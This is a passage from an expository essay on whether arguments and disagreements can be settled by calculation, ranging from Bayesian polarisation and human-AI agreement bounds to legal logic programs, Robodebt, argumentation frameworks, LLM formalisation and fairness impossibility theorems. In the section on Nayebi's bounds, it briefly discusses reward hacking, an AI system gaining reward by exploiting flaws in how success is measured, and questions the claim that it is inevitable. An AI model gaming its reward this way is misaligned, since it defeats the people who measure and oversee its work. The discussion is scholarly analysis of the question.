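The finding about how people judge studies has held up better than the finding about polarisation. Lord and his colleagues had measured polarisation by asking students how their attitudes had changed. When Arthur Miller and three colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, participants again reported moving apart, but the attitudes they stated before and after did not show it. The original experiment also had no group that saw evidence on only one side, or none at all. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three survey experiments, including one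 on the death penalty, in which they assigned the information at random. They found no sign that contrary evidence strengthened people's existing views. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had tested whether corrections of politicians' false claims had a similar effect. Across 52 issues and more than 10,000 people, they hardly ever found it.

Some polarisation may even be rational. In 2014 Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people who follow Bayes's rule can move in opposite directions on the same evidence, if what the evidence means depends on something else that they disagree about. Suppose county officials announce that a bridge is sound. Two residents agree about how officials behave:

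- Candid officials make such an announcement 40% of the time if the bridge is sound and 10% of the time if it is not.
- Officials who cover things up do so 10% of the time if the bridge is sound, since they see no need to speak, and 40% of the time if it is not.

One resident is 90% sure that the officials are candid, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge is unsafe. Her neighbour is 90% sure that they cover things up, and puts the chance at 80%. After the announcement, Bayes's rule lowers her estimate to 8% and raises his to 92%. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, because the residents had different priors about the officials.

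Jern and his colleagues showed that polarisation alone does not prove anyone irrational, but not that the Stanford students were rational. Lord and his colleagues had already granted that it is reasonable to be suspicious of a study that contradicts a well-supported belief. They criticised the students for discounting the unwelcome study because of what they believed and then treating the remaining evidence as a further reason to believe it.

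### Agreement between people and AI systems

Researchers have recently applied this theory to people and AI systems. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended Aaronson's framework to groups that have to agree about many objectives at once, such as how helpful, honest and harmless an AI system's answers are. In the final version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, there are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. For every objective, all the agents' estimates have to come within ε of each other with high probability. Nayebi proved that in some cases any method of communication needs a number of bits proportional to at least

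M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the agents quadruples it. Nayebi's agents don't need a common prior, because they keep talking until what remains uncertain fits a single prior. This can take a number of messages proportional to D, the number of possible situations. But the agents are honest and fully rational, and they understand what every message reveals about its sender. Nayebi chose these generous conditions because any difficulty that arises under them should be at least as bad in practice.

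He concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI system is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list. The bound supports this conclusion only if the full list is enormous. Going from 5 objectives to 500 multiplies the bound by 100, which a computer might easily handle. The bound is also a worst case, and human values may overlap enough that agreement on some would settle others.

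In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's own summary, one side pointed out that an AI model's initial training is still subject to the bound, because somebody has to supply the bits at some stage. The other replied that training on 30 trillion words or word fragments already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others. Both points are right, and together they suggest that the bound is true but may not be what makes alignment hard.

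The amount of computation required looks worse. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and a very loose standard of agreement, Nayebi's upper limit on the number of steps has more than ten trillion digits. That limit applies to one particular procedure, so a faster one may exist. But Nayebi also proves that any procedure of the same sampling type can need a huge number of samples when the disagreement concerns a very rare situation. He infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system gains reward by exploiting errors in how people measure success, is inevitable when there are very many possible situations. The proof shows that the agents will overlook some rare situations, but not that an AI system will find and exploit them.

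*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid most of this difficulty by requiring less of the participants. In its example, a doctor and a computer model discuss a new patient every day and later learn the outcome. They only have to be calibrated, and don't need to be Bayesians or share a prior. Being calibrated means that when one of them says 70%, the patient turns out to have the disease about 70% of the time. This also has to hold when we count only the days on which the other had just said, for example, 40%.

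That condition is enough to recover Aaronson's bound. On all but a fraction δ of days, the doctor's and the model's predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, and they become more accurate the longer the exchange lasts. An efficient algorithm can turn any predictive model into one that meets the condition. If the two only have to agree on a treatment, each can recommend one, and the limit falls to 1/(δε) rounds.

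The record of outcomes replaces the common prior, because it corrects anyone whose probabilities are systematically wrong. This works well in medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and other fields with many similar cases. It helps the engineer and the commissioner much less, because they have only one bridge and will never learn what would have happened if they had made the other decision.

Language models do not meet the condition without help. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents a maze to solve together, with each agent seeing only half of the squares. They tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and the small GPT-5.4-nano. For three of the four, exchanging probabilities for the next move worked no better than naming a move. When the researchers corrected the probabilities using 100 other mazes with known solutions,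 the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

Part of the improvement came from the exit always being at the bottom right, which made down or right the correct move 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5. Shi and colleagues also let two of the models send each other their entire responses, including their reasoning. These pairs solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

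## Why do legal and everyday arguments resist fixed rules?

Aumann's ideal reasoners and the AI agents in the maze had precisely defined questions to answer. In most arguments, people also have to work out what the question means and which facts are relevant. Law seems well suited to settling these matters by calculation, because legislators write down the rules and define many of the terms.

### A nationality law as a computer program

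The British Nationality Act 1981 created several new classes of citizenship and was controversial. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student in the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how the group turned her translation into a working program. They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions.

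Under the Act's first clause, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or is "settled" in the country. As a rule, this becomes roughly:

x becomes a British citizen on date y if

- x was born in the United Kingdom on date y,
- y is 1 January 1983 or later,
- z is a parent of x, and
- on date y, z was either a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

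The letters can stand for any person or date, and further rules define "parent" and "settled".

Prolog works backwards from a conclusion to its conditions. In the group's example, a user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule with that conclusion, looks for the facts the rule needs, and asks the user for any it lacks. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, and his father had been a citizen with the right to live there on the day before the Act took effect. The program answers that Peter is a citizen under the first clause. If the user types "how", it displays the rule and the conditions it has established, and the user can ask how it established each one. Two officials who disagreed about Peter could trace these explanations back to the fact they disputed.

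By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would take about 500. They found fewer ambiguous passages than they had expected and could usually tell what the drafters had meant.

Making the rules fit together was harder. The group first treated parenthood as permanent. But under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Because a man could become a child's "father" years after the birth, the group had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent. They saw no alternative to this trial and error. Although a program can prove that a conclusion follows from the rules, nobody can similarly prove that the rules match the Act.

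The Act does not define some of its conditions, such as being of good character or having sufficient knowledge of English. The program treats these as met and includes them in its answer, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. This makes the assumption clear, but someone else must still decide the part that people are most likely to argue about. Sergot and colleagues also stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, which would include arguing from earlier cases. They had picked this Act partly because in 1983 there was not yet a body of court decisions about it.

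### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher Hart showed in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that ordinary nouns cause the same trouble as obviously vague phrases like "good character". He imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

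Deduction is little help in borderline cases. The syllogism "No vehicle may enter the park, a bicycle is a vehicle, so no bicycle may enter the park" is valid, but the parties are arguing about its second premise, so somebody has to decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle.

Whether an ordinary or legal term applies to an unforeseen case is unsettled until someone decides. Hart called this feature of language open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

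Hart also argued that we should not want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet there matters more than the convenience of motorists. If a child arrives in an electric toy car, the council has to decide whether quiet also matters more than the child's fun, a question it may never have considered.

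The council could have defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. A computer could apply that definition, which would settle the case of the toy car but also keep out electric wheelchairs. Hart objected that such definitions settle questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

Hart still considered rules useful. Most cases are plain, and he thought that a short rule against killing works well because very few other considerations outweigh a death. He complained that legal theorists tend either to ignore the uncertainty in rules or to exaggerate it. The nationality program supports his view that both are mistakes, since it handled dates and places of birth with little difficulty but could not handle the requirement of good character.

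The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even Hart's plain cases were less plain than they looked. Schauer (2008) retells Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the council meant to forbid memorials. A judge could stop the patriots because the words of the rule cover the truck, or let them go ahead because the memorial falls outside the rule's purpose. Lawyers disagree about which the judge should do. A programmer could easily implement the first policy, but to implement the second they would have to state the rule's purpose, and the council may never have agreed on one.

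### Correct division, false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong for a different reason. The rule was fairly precise. Social security payments depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for people who had under-reported their earnings. It took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

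Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all, and then leaves her job to study. She claims a student benefit and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The system divides $26,000 by 26, gets $1,000, and infers that she concealed $1,000 in every fortnight of her studies. The division is correct, but the inference rests on the false premise that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

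The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a former student who had a very similar experience. It also cites official figures showing that around 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. So the premise was false for a large group of people, many of whom were likely to need benefits.

The department invited people to show that its inference was wrong. If they didn't, it demanded the money, sometimes for benefits paid as far back as 2010. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge called this "a massive failure of public administration" and wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen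 that many recipients had no steady income.

In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

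Before the scheme began, the department in charge of social policy had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, according to a Royal Commission finding summarised in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful.

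The Royal Commission recommended that departments document the basis for their assumptions and open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. This is good advice because the fault lay in an assumption that almost anyone who had worked irregular shifts could have objected to, and rechecking the division would not have revealed it.

### Conclusions that new facts overturn

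Under Robodebt, an inference stood unless the person concerned disproved it. The Nationality Act contains an inference of the same form, but in the person's favour. It treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown".

Prolog can handle exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. When Sergot and colleagues considered using this throughout the clause on abandoned babies, they found that it would reverse the law. The program could not prove that an unknown parent was a citizen, so it would treat the baby as having no qualifying parent. That would count as showing the contrary, and the baby would lose its citizenship because nobody knew who its parents were. The group therefore wrote a rule under which the contrary is shown only when both parents have been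 identified and neither qualifies.

Suppose the parents turn up a year later and neither qualifies. We would then have to withdraw the conclusion that the baby was a citizen. Sergot and colleagues remark that the drafters seem not to have anticipated this, since the Act has no provision for it.

Deductive logic never requires anyone to withdraw a conclusion in this way. If a conclusion follows from certain premises, it is true in every situation where those premises are all true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of these situations, and the conclusion still holds in the rest. The argument about the baby is defeasible, meaning it gives good reason for its conclusion but new information can overturn it. Most everyday arguments are defeasible too.

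The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that logicians had neglected such arguments because they took mathematics as their model. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he proposed a scheme for laying them out, and his main example is also about nationality.

| Part of the argument | Toulmin's example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject |
| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects |
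| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners, or he has since become an American |

In conversation, people usually give only the grounds and the claim, and leave the listener to supply the warrant. Leibniz left out the warrant when he argued that whatever was good for the Polish nobles was good for Poland.

It is hard to turn Toulmin's argument into a usable deduction by adding the missing premise. If the premise is "everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject", the argument is valid but the premise is false. Weakening it to "people born in Bermuda are *generally* British subjects" makes it true, but then it no longer follows that Harry is one. A drafter could try to build every exception into the premise, but then nobody could conclude that Harry is a British subject without first investigating his parents and his later life, and the next unusual case might still reveal an exception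 the drafter had missed.

Toulmin's scheme helps people find the part of an argument that they disagree about, but it doesn't determine who wins when someone rebuts a rebuttal.

### Which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for this that ignores what the arguments are about. It requires only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Suppose a lender sues a borrower, and the court hears three arguments:

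- A: The borrower signed the contract, so the borrower owes the money.
- B: The borrower signed under duress, as a witness confirms, so the contract does not count.
- C: The witness was abroad on the day of the signing, so the testimony is worthless.

If argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B, then C defends A. In the cautious version of Dung's method, we start with no arguments accepted. In each round, we accept an argument only if arguments we have already accepted defend it against every attacker. We stop when a round changes nothing.

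| Round | Newly accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Nothing attacks it |
| 2 | A | Only B attacks it, and C, which we have accepted, attacks B |
| 3 | None | Only B is left, and nothing we have accepted attacks C |

The method accepts A and C and rejects B, so the borrower owes the money. Adding B defeated A, and adding C restored it, as should happen with a defeasible argument.

Now we add a fourth argument, D: a receptionist saw the witness at the signing, so the witness was not abroad. C and D contradict each other, so each attacks the other. We can accept C only if we have already accepted an argument that attacks D, but the only such argument is C itself. The same is true of D with the roles reversed, so we can accept neither. Whether we can accept A or B depends on C, so we can't accept those either, and the cautious version ends with an empty list.

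Dung also defined more permissive versions, which look for sets of arguments that contain no conflict and can counter every attack from outside. Two such sets cannot be made any larger here: A and C, which make up the lender's case, and B and D, which make up the borrower's. A reasonable person could defend either, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. A court still has to decide, so it applies a rule about the burden of proof. The party who alleges duress usually has to prove it, so the lender would win.

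The cautious version is also quick to compute. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a list of 100 arguments needs at most 101 rounds. Determining whether at least one defensible set contains a given argument is much harder in general. Like the registrar's problem of scheduling exams, it is among the hardest problems in NP.

The result of Dung's method depends entirely on two inputs, one of which is the list of arguments. If the borrower's lawyer finds that the record of the witness's trip belongs to someone else with the same name, this new argument attacks C. Nothing attacks the new argument, so the borrower wins. The outcome therefore depends on when the list closes. Courts close it with deadlines and rules of evidence, but in an ordinary quarrel either side can bring up something new the next day.

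The other input, the record of attacks, also takes judgement. The borrower may reply that the threat came by telephone and that the witness heard it from abroad. If so, C doesn't attack B. Even if C does discredit the witness, it shows only that one piece of evidence for duress is bad, not that there was no duress. The basic method doesn't distinguish between refuting a claim and removing its support. It also doesn't record how strong an argument is, or how much the parties care about the values behind it.

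### Writing down common sense

The lawyers in this case also relied on a lot of knowledge that nobody stated. C is an objection only because a person can't be in two countries at once. A program that has to recognise attacks for itself needs that fact and an enormous number of others.

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write this knowledge down by hand. He and his colleagues entered statements in a formal language, for example that people stay dead once they die and that a glass of water should be carried upright. They hoped Cyc would eventually have enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. Cyc was the closest anyone has come to compiling the encyclopedia Leibniz needed for his universal language.

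The project soon had to handle defeasible knowledge. To hold both "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire", Lenat's team divided the statements into contexts, each of which had to be consistent only with itself. They also had Cyc gather arguments for and against a conclusion instead of expecting a single proof. Sensible statements could still combine to give absurd results. In a well-known early case, Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor and asked whether he was still a person while he shaved, because it had a rule that people have no electrical parts and treated Fred-while-shaving as one object that included the razor.

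An extra rule can fix the razor, but hearing aids and pacemakers need rules too, and a pacemaker really is inside the person. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. Companies and government agencies had used it for specialised tasks, but it had never acquired general common sense or begun to do most of its own learning. That failure, after nearly forty years of work, is good evidence that writing common sense down by hand is impractical, though it doesn't prove that it is impossible.

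### What language models changed

Large language models acquired much of this knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes, so nobody had to enter a rule about razors. They can be used to settle an argument in two ways. The model can translate the argument into logic, and a conventional program called a solver is then run on the translation. Alternatively, the model can judge the argument in its original wording.

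Translation into formal logic is much easier than it was for Sadri in 1983. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that language models have made it feasible across a wide range of subjects. It is attractive because solvers are reliable and can explain their results, but they need precise logical input. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) still calls formalisation a bottleneck because doing it well takes human effort, and notes that formal specifications often capture much less than the informal descriptions they come from.

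*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) says the central difficulty is capturing what the original sentences mean. The obstacles it lists include negation, ambiguous references, unstated background knowledge and the order of words like "every" and "some". For example, "Every inspector missed a crack" may mean that they all missed the same crack, or that each of them missed some crack or other. The two readings have different formulas in Frege's notation. If a lawyer concludes from the sentence that a single crack escaped all the inspectors, the argument is valid on the first reading and invalid on the second. A solver can give the right verdict on either formula, but it has no information about which one the speaker meant.

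A translation into logic can also lose part of a sentence. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a system that represents each sentence as an event, with separate entries for who acted and what they acted on. In one example, a faulty translation omits the second entry, which was a building. To catch such errors, the system turns the logic back into English and measures how similar the result is to the original. This works well when the building is missing, but it may work less well when a "not" is missing, since "the witness was abroad" and "the witness was not abroad" differ by only one word.

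Mathematicians have the same problem when they check whether a theorem stated in Lean expresses what its author meant. But they usually have to check only one statement and its definitions, and they agree on what the informal version means. In a legal argument, every premise needs this check, and the parties may be in court because they read the contract differently.

A model that evaluates the argument directly does not need it translated. Given the park rule and the facts about the war memorial, it can generate an answer in plain English that a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and endangers nobody, so the council probably did not mean to ban it. No one has to define "vehicle" first, and the model can use a new fact as soon as someone mentions it.

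A language model lacks the guarantee that formal rules provide. If the rules and facts in the nationality program are right, its conclusion about Peter must also be right, and a sceptic can trace every step by typing "how". A language model can also list its reasons when asked, but the list may not describe how it reached the answer, and the answer may change if someone words the question differently. The patriots' opponents could dispute the model's reasons, as they could dispute a judge's, but they could not settle the matter by checking its steps.

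## What can calculation do when people disagree about values?

Leibniz thought his method would cover ethics as well as mathematics. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), complained that philosophers kept promising to make morals as certain as geometry or algebra, although "no one has ever been able to advance a single step" in the proofs. He also noticed that they would write for pages about what is and is not the case, then suddenly start writing about what people ought to do, without explaining how they got from one to the other.

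Suppose the engineer argues that the bridge has a 1 in 200 chance of collapsing next year, so the county ought to close it. Frege's rules do not permit this step unless the engineer adds a premise, such as that the county ought to close any bridge with at least that chance of collapsing. But this premise is also about what the county ought to do, and no inspection of the bridge could establish it.

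Logicians have found trivial exceptions to Hume's claim that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. In 1960 Arthur Prior pointed out that any statement implies a weaker one that adds an alternative with "or". "The bridge is rusty" implies "either the bridge is rusty or the county ought to close it", but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do about the bridge. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, describes the later commentary on Hume's remark as a "continuous roar".

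Hume also held that moral judgements come from feeling. That claim is more controversial than the gap between "is" and "ought", and someone can reject it and still accept the gap. He left reason with two uses in practical matters. We can use it to learn that something we would want or fear exists, and to work out how to get or avoid it. Someone who reaches for a fruit that turns out to taste horrible has made a mistake in the first use, which better information would have prevented.

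The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a related distinction in the 1940s. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and they disagree in attitude when they want things that cannot both happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of a boy, John, who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway.

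Most disputes mix the two. A union asking for higher wages may disagree with the company about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, but they also want different things. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, their attitudes affect which facts are relevant. Stevenson thought that such a dispute ends when the parties want the same thing, even if they still disagree about some of the facts, and that agreeing on all the facts won't end it if they still want different things. He concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, and Yale apparently refused him tenure because of this view.

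### Adding up reasons

People have tried to calculate anyway. In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin whether he should take a job with an English nobleman. Franklin replied that he didn't know enough to tell Priestley what to decide, but could tell him how. Priestley should draw a line down a sheet of paper and spend three or four days listing reasons for the job on one side and reasons against it on the other. Then he should cross out reasons that balanced. If one reason in favour seemed as strong as two against, he should cross out all three. Whatever was left would show him what to do. Franklin called this "moral or prudential algebra".

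Suppose Priestley's list had a better salary on one side, and a long move and dependence on a patron on the other. If the salary weighs 5 and the other two weigh 2 each, he should take the job. If dependence weighs 4, he should turn it down. Priestley has to supply these weights himself. Franklin admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra, and claimed only that he was less likely to do something rash after considering each one separately. That is a reasonable claim about one person's decision, but two people with the same list may cross out different reasons, and the method gives them no way to determine who is right.

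In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed measuring each pleasure or pain by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it will come, and whether more of the same or the opposite is likely to follow. A legislator would total the pleasures and pains that an act causes for one person, repeat this for everyone affected, and add up the results. Later writers called this the felicific calculus.

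For example, a town might have to decide whether to allow an open-air concert that would please 200 people for three hours and keep 50 neighbours awake for the same three hours. Let an hour of the concert be worth 2 units of pleasure to each listener, and let an hour of lost sleep cost each neighbour 5 units of pain:

- pleasure: 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200
- pain: 50 × 3 × 5 = 750

The town should allow the concert. But if an hour of lost sleep counts as 10 units of pain, the total is 1,500 and the town should forbid it.

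Bentham had no unit of intensity, so he could not say whether a pleasure's intensity was 5 or 10. He defended his method by comparing it to how people value land, where buyers consider how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he conceded that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasures the land will give them, because that depends on how each of them uses it. The $14.2 million value of a statistical life avoids this problem by replacing intensity with what people will pay, though that depends partly on how much money they have.

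Even a perfect unit of pleasure and pain would not have made Bentham's sum neutral, because his procedure allows one person's pleasure to make up for another person's pain. A neighbour who believes that people have a right to sleep at night will reject that trade-off whatever the numbers are. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement, but he thought that judgements would become more exact the closer they came to it.

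### Two kinds of fairness

Many American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them had faced new charges within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. It had rated 48% of the white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

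Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues checked this with ProPublica's data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016). Among defendants with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Northpointe could also cite ProPublica's own tables, in which the program's warnings were right for 59% of the white defendants it flagged and 63% of the Black defendants it flagged.

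Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. To see how both could be right, imagine two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
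| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

People who are flagged are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to.

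Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of reoffenders that the tool catches. The share of non-reoffenders that it flags is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

For the first group this is 1 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 20%, and for the second it is 1/4 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 5%. If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the tool must wrongly flag a larger share of one group, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

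*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It sets three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 70% reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict everyone's behaviour perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

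The proof is short. Under the first condition, the average score in a group equals p, the share that reoffends. If reoffenders have an average score of x and non-reoffenders an average of y, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which we can rearrange as

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups, but p is larger in one. In that group the left side is larger and the right side is smaller, so the equation cannot hold for both groups unless both sides are zero. In that case x = 1 and y = 0, and every prediction is perfect. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human judge as much as to a program.

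Making the imaginary tool wrongly flag 20% of the second group too would equalize its error rates. But it would then flag 12 more people who will not reoffend, and a flag in that group would be right only half the time. Chouldechova tried a less crude adjustment on the real data, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that the predictions were then right for 69% of Black defendants and still 59% of white ones. To get equal outcomes, she told ProPublica, "You would have to treat people differently." Officials in Broward County said they had changed nothing.

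### What the theorems left open

The proofs ended the hope of satisfying both sides with a better formula, but they did not show which side had the better idea of fairness. A critic of COMPAS quoted by ProPublica thought the score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found it hard to call a rule fair if a score of 7 meant different things for different races. But they thought courts had a duty to look for policies that made mistakes less harmful, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail.

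The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that of the proposed statistical tests, only the one Northpointe relied on might be a requirement of fairness. In a simplified version of his example, each person has a coin with a known bias. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time. In another room, the figures are 60% and 40%. A program reads each coin's bias and predicts the more likely side. Among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for an average of 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Yet on average half the coins in each room land heads, and nobody could predict them better. The program also ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly.

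This is a good argument that unequal error rates do not prove a prediction unfair. It shows less about what a court should do with the prediction, which Hedden treats as a separate question. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply accepts the coin example but argues that it does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and that the other tests might still be necessary for some of them.

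Mathematicians have continued to find trade-offs. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that total unfairness, measured by conditions like those of Kleinberg and colleagues, depends on how inaccurate the predictions are and how much the groups differ. A more accurate score therefore reduces the total, but someone still has to choose how to distribute the unfairness that remains. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows a way to pass both tests when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's formula still holds, so an imperfect tool can pass both only if the groups end up reoffending at the same rate.

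*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of such tests can certify that a program is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a program that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. But that test may pick out a difference that nobody would call unfair. People would have to decide whether the difference is unfair, as they did with the tests already on the list.

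### Voting on it

People who cannot agree on values can vote, and a voting rule is also a computation. Suppose three county commissioners have to choose between repairing the bridge, leaving it open as it is, and closing it:

| Commissioner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose voters use the bridge | Repair | Leave open | Close |
| B, who wants to save money | Leave open | Close | Repair |
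| C, who worries about safety | Close | Repair | Leave open |

Commissioners A and C prefer repairing the bridge to leaving it open. A and B prefer leaving it open to closing it. B and C prefer closing it to repairing it. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each commissioner's own ranking is consistent. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the remaining option, that remaining option always wins. The chair can therefore get any result by choosing the order of the votes.

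The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority rule would not remove the underlying problem. He considered every rule that combines voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, and set three modest conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings the voters have. If every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place it higher. The overall order of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow showed that a rule can meet all three conditions only if it makes one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

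For example, awarding points for first, second and third place avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. A commissioner could change whether repair beats closure just by moving "leave open" up or down in their ranking.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. Cycles cannot arise if the options lie on a single scale, such as cost, and every voter prefers options closer to their own favourite. A rule could also take account of how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. But then someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which again requires the unit that Bentham lacked.

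Voting on reasons can also produce contradictions. Suppose three judges agree that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
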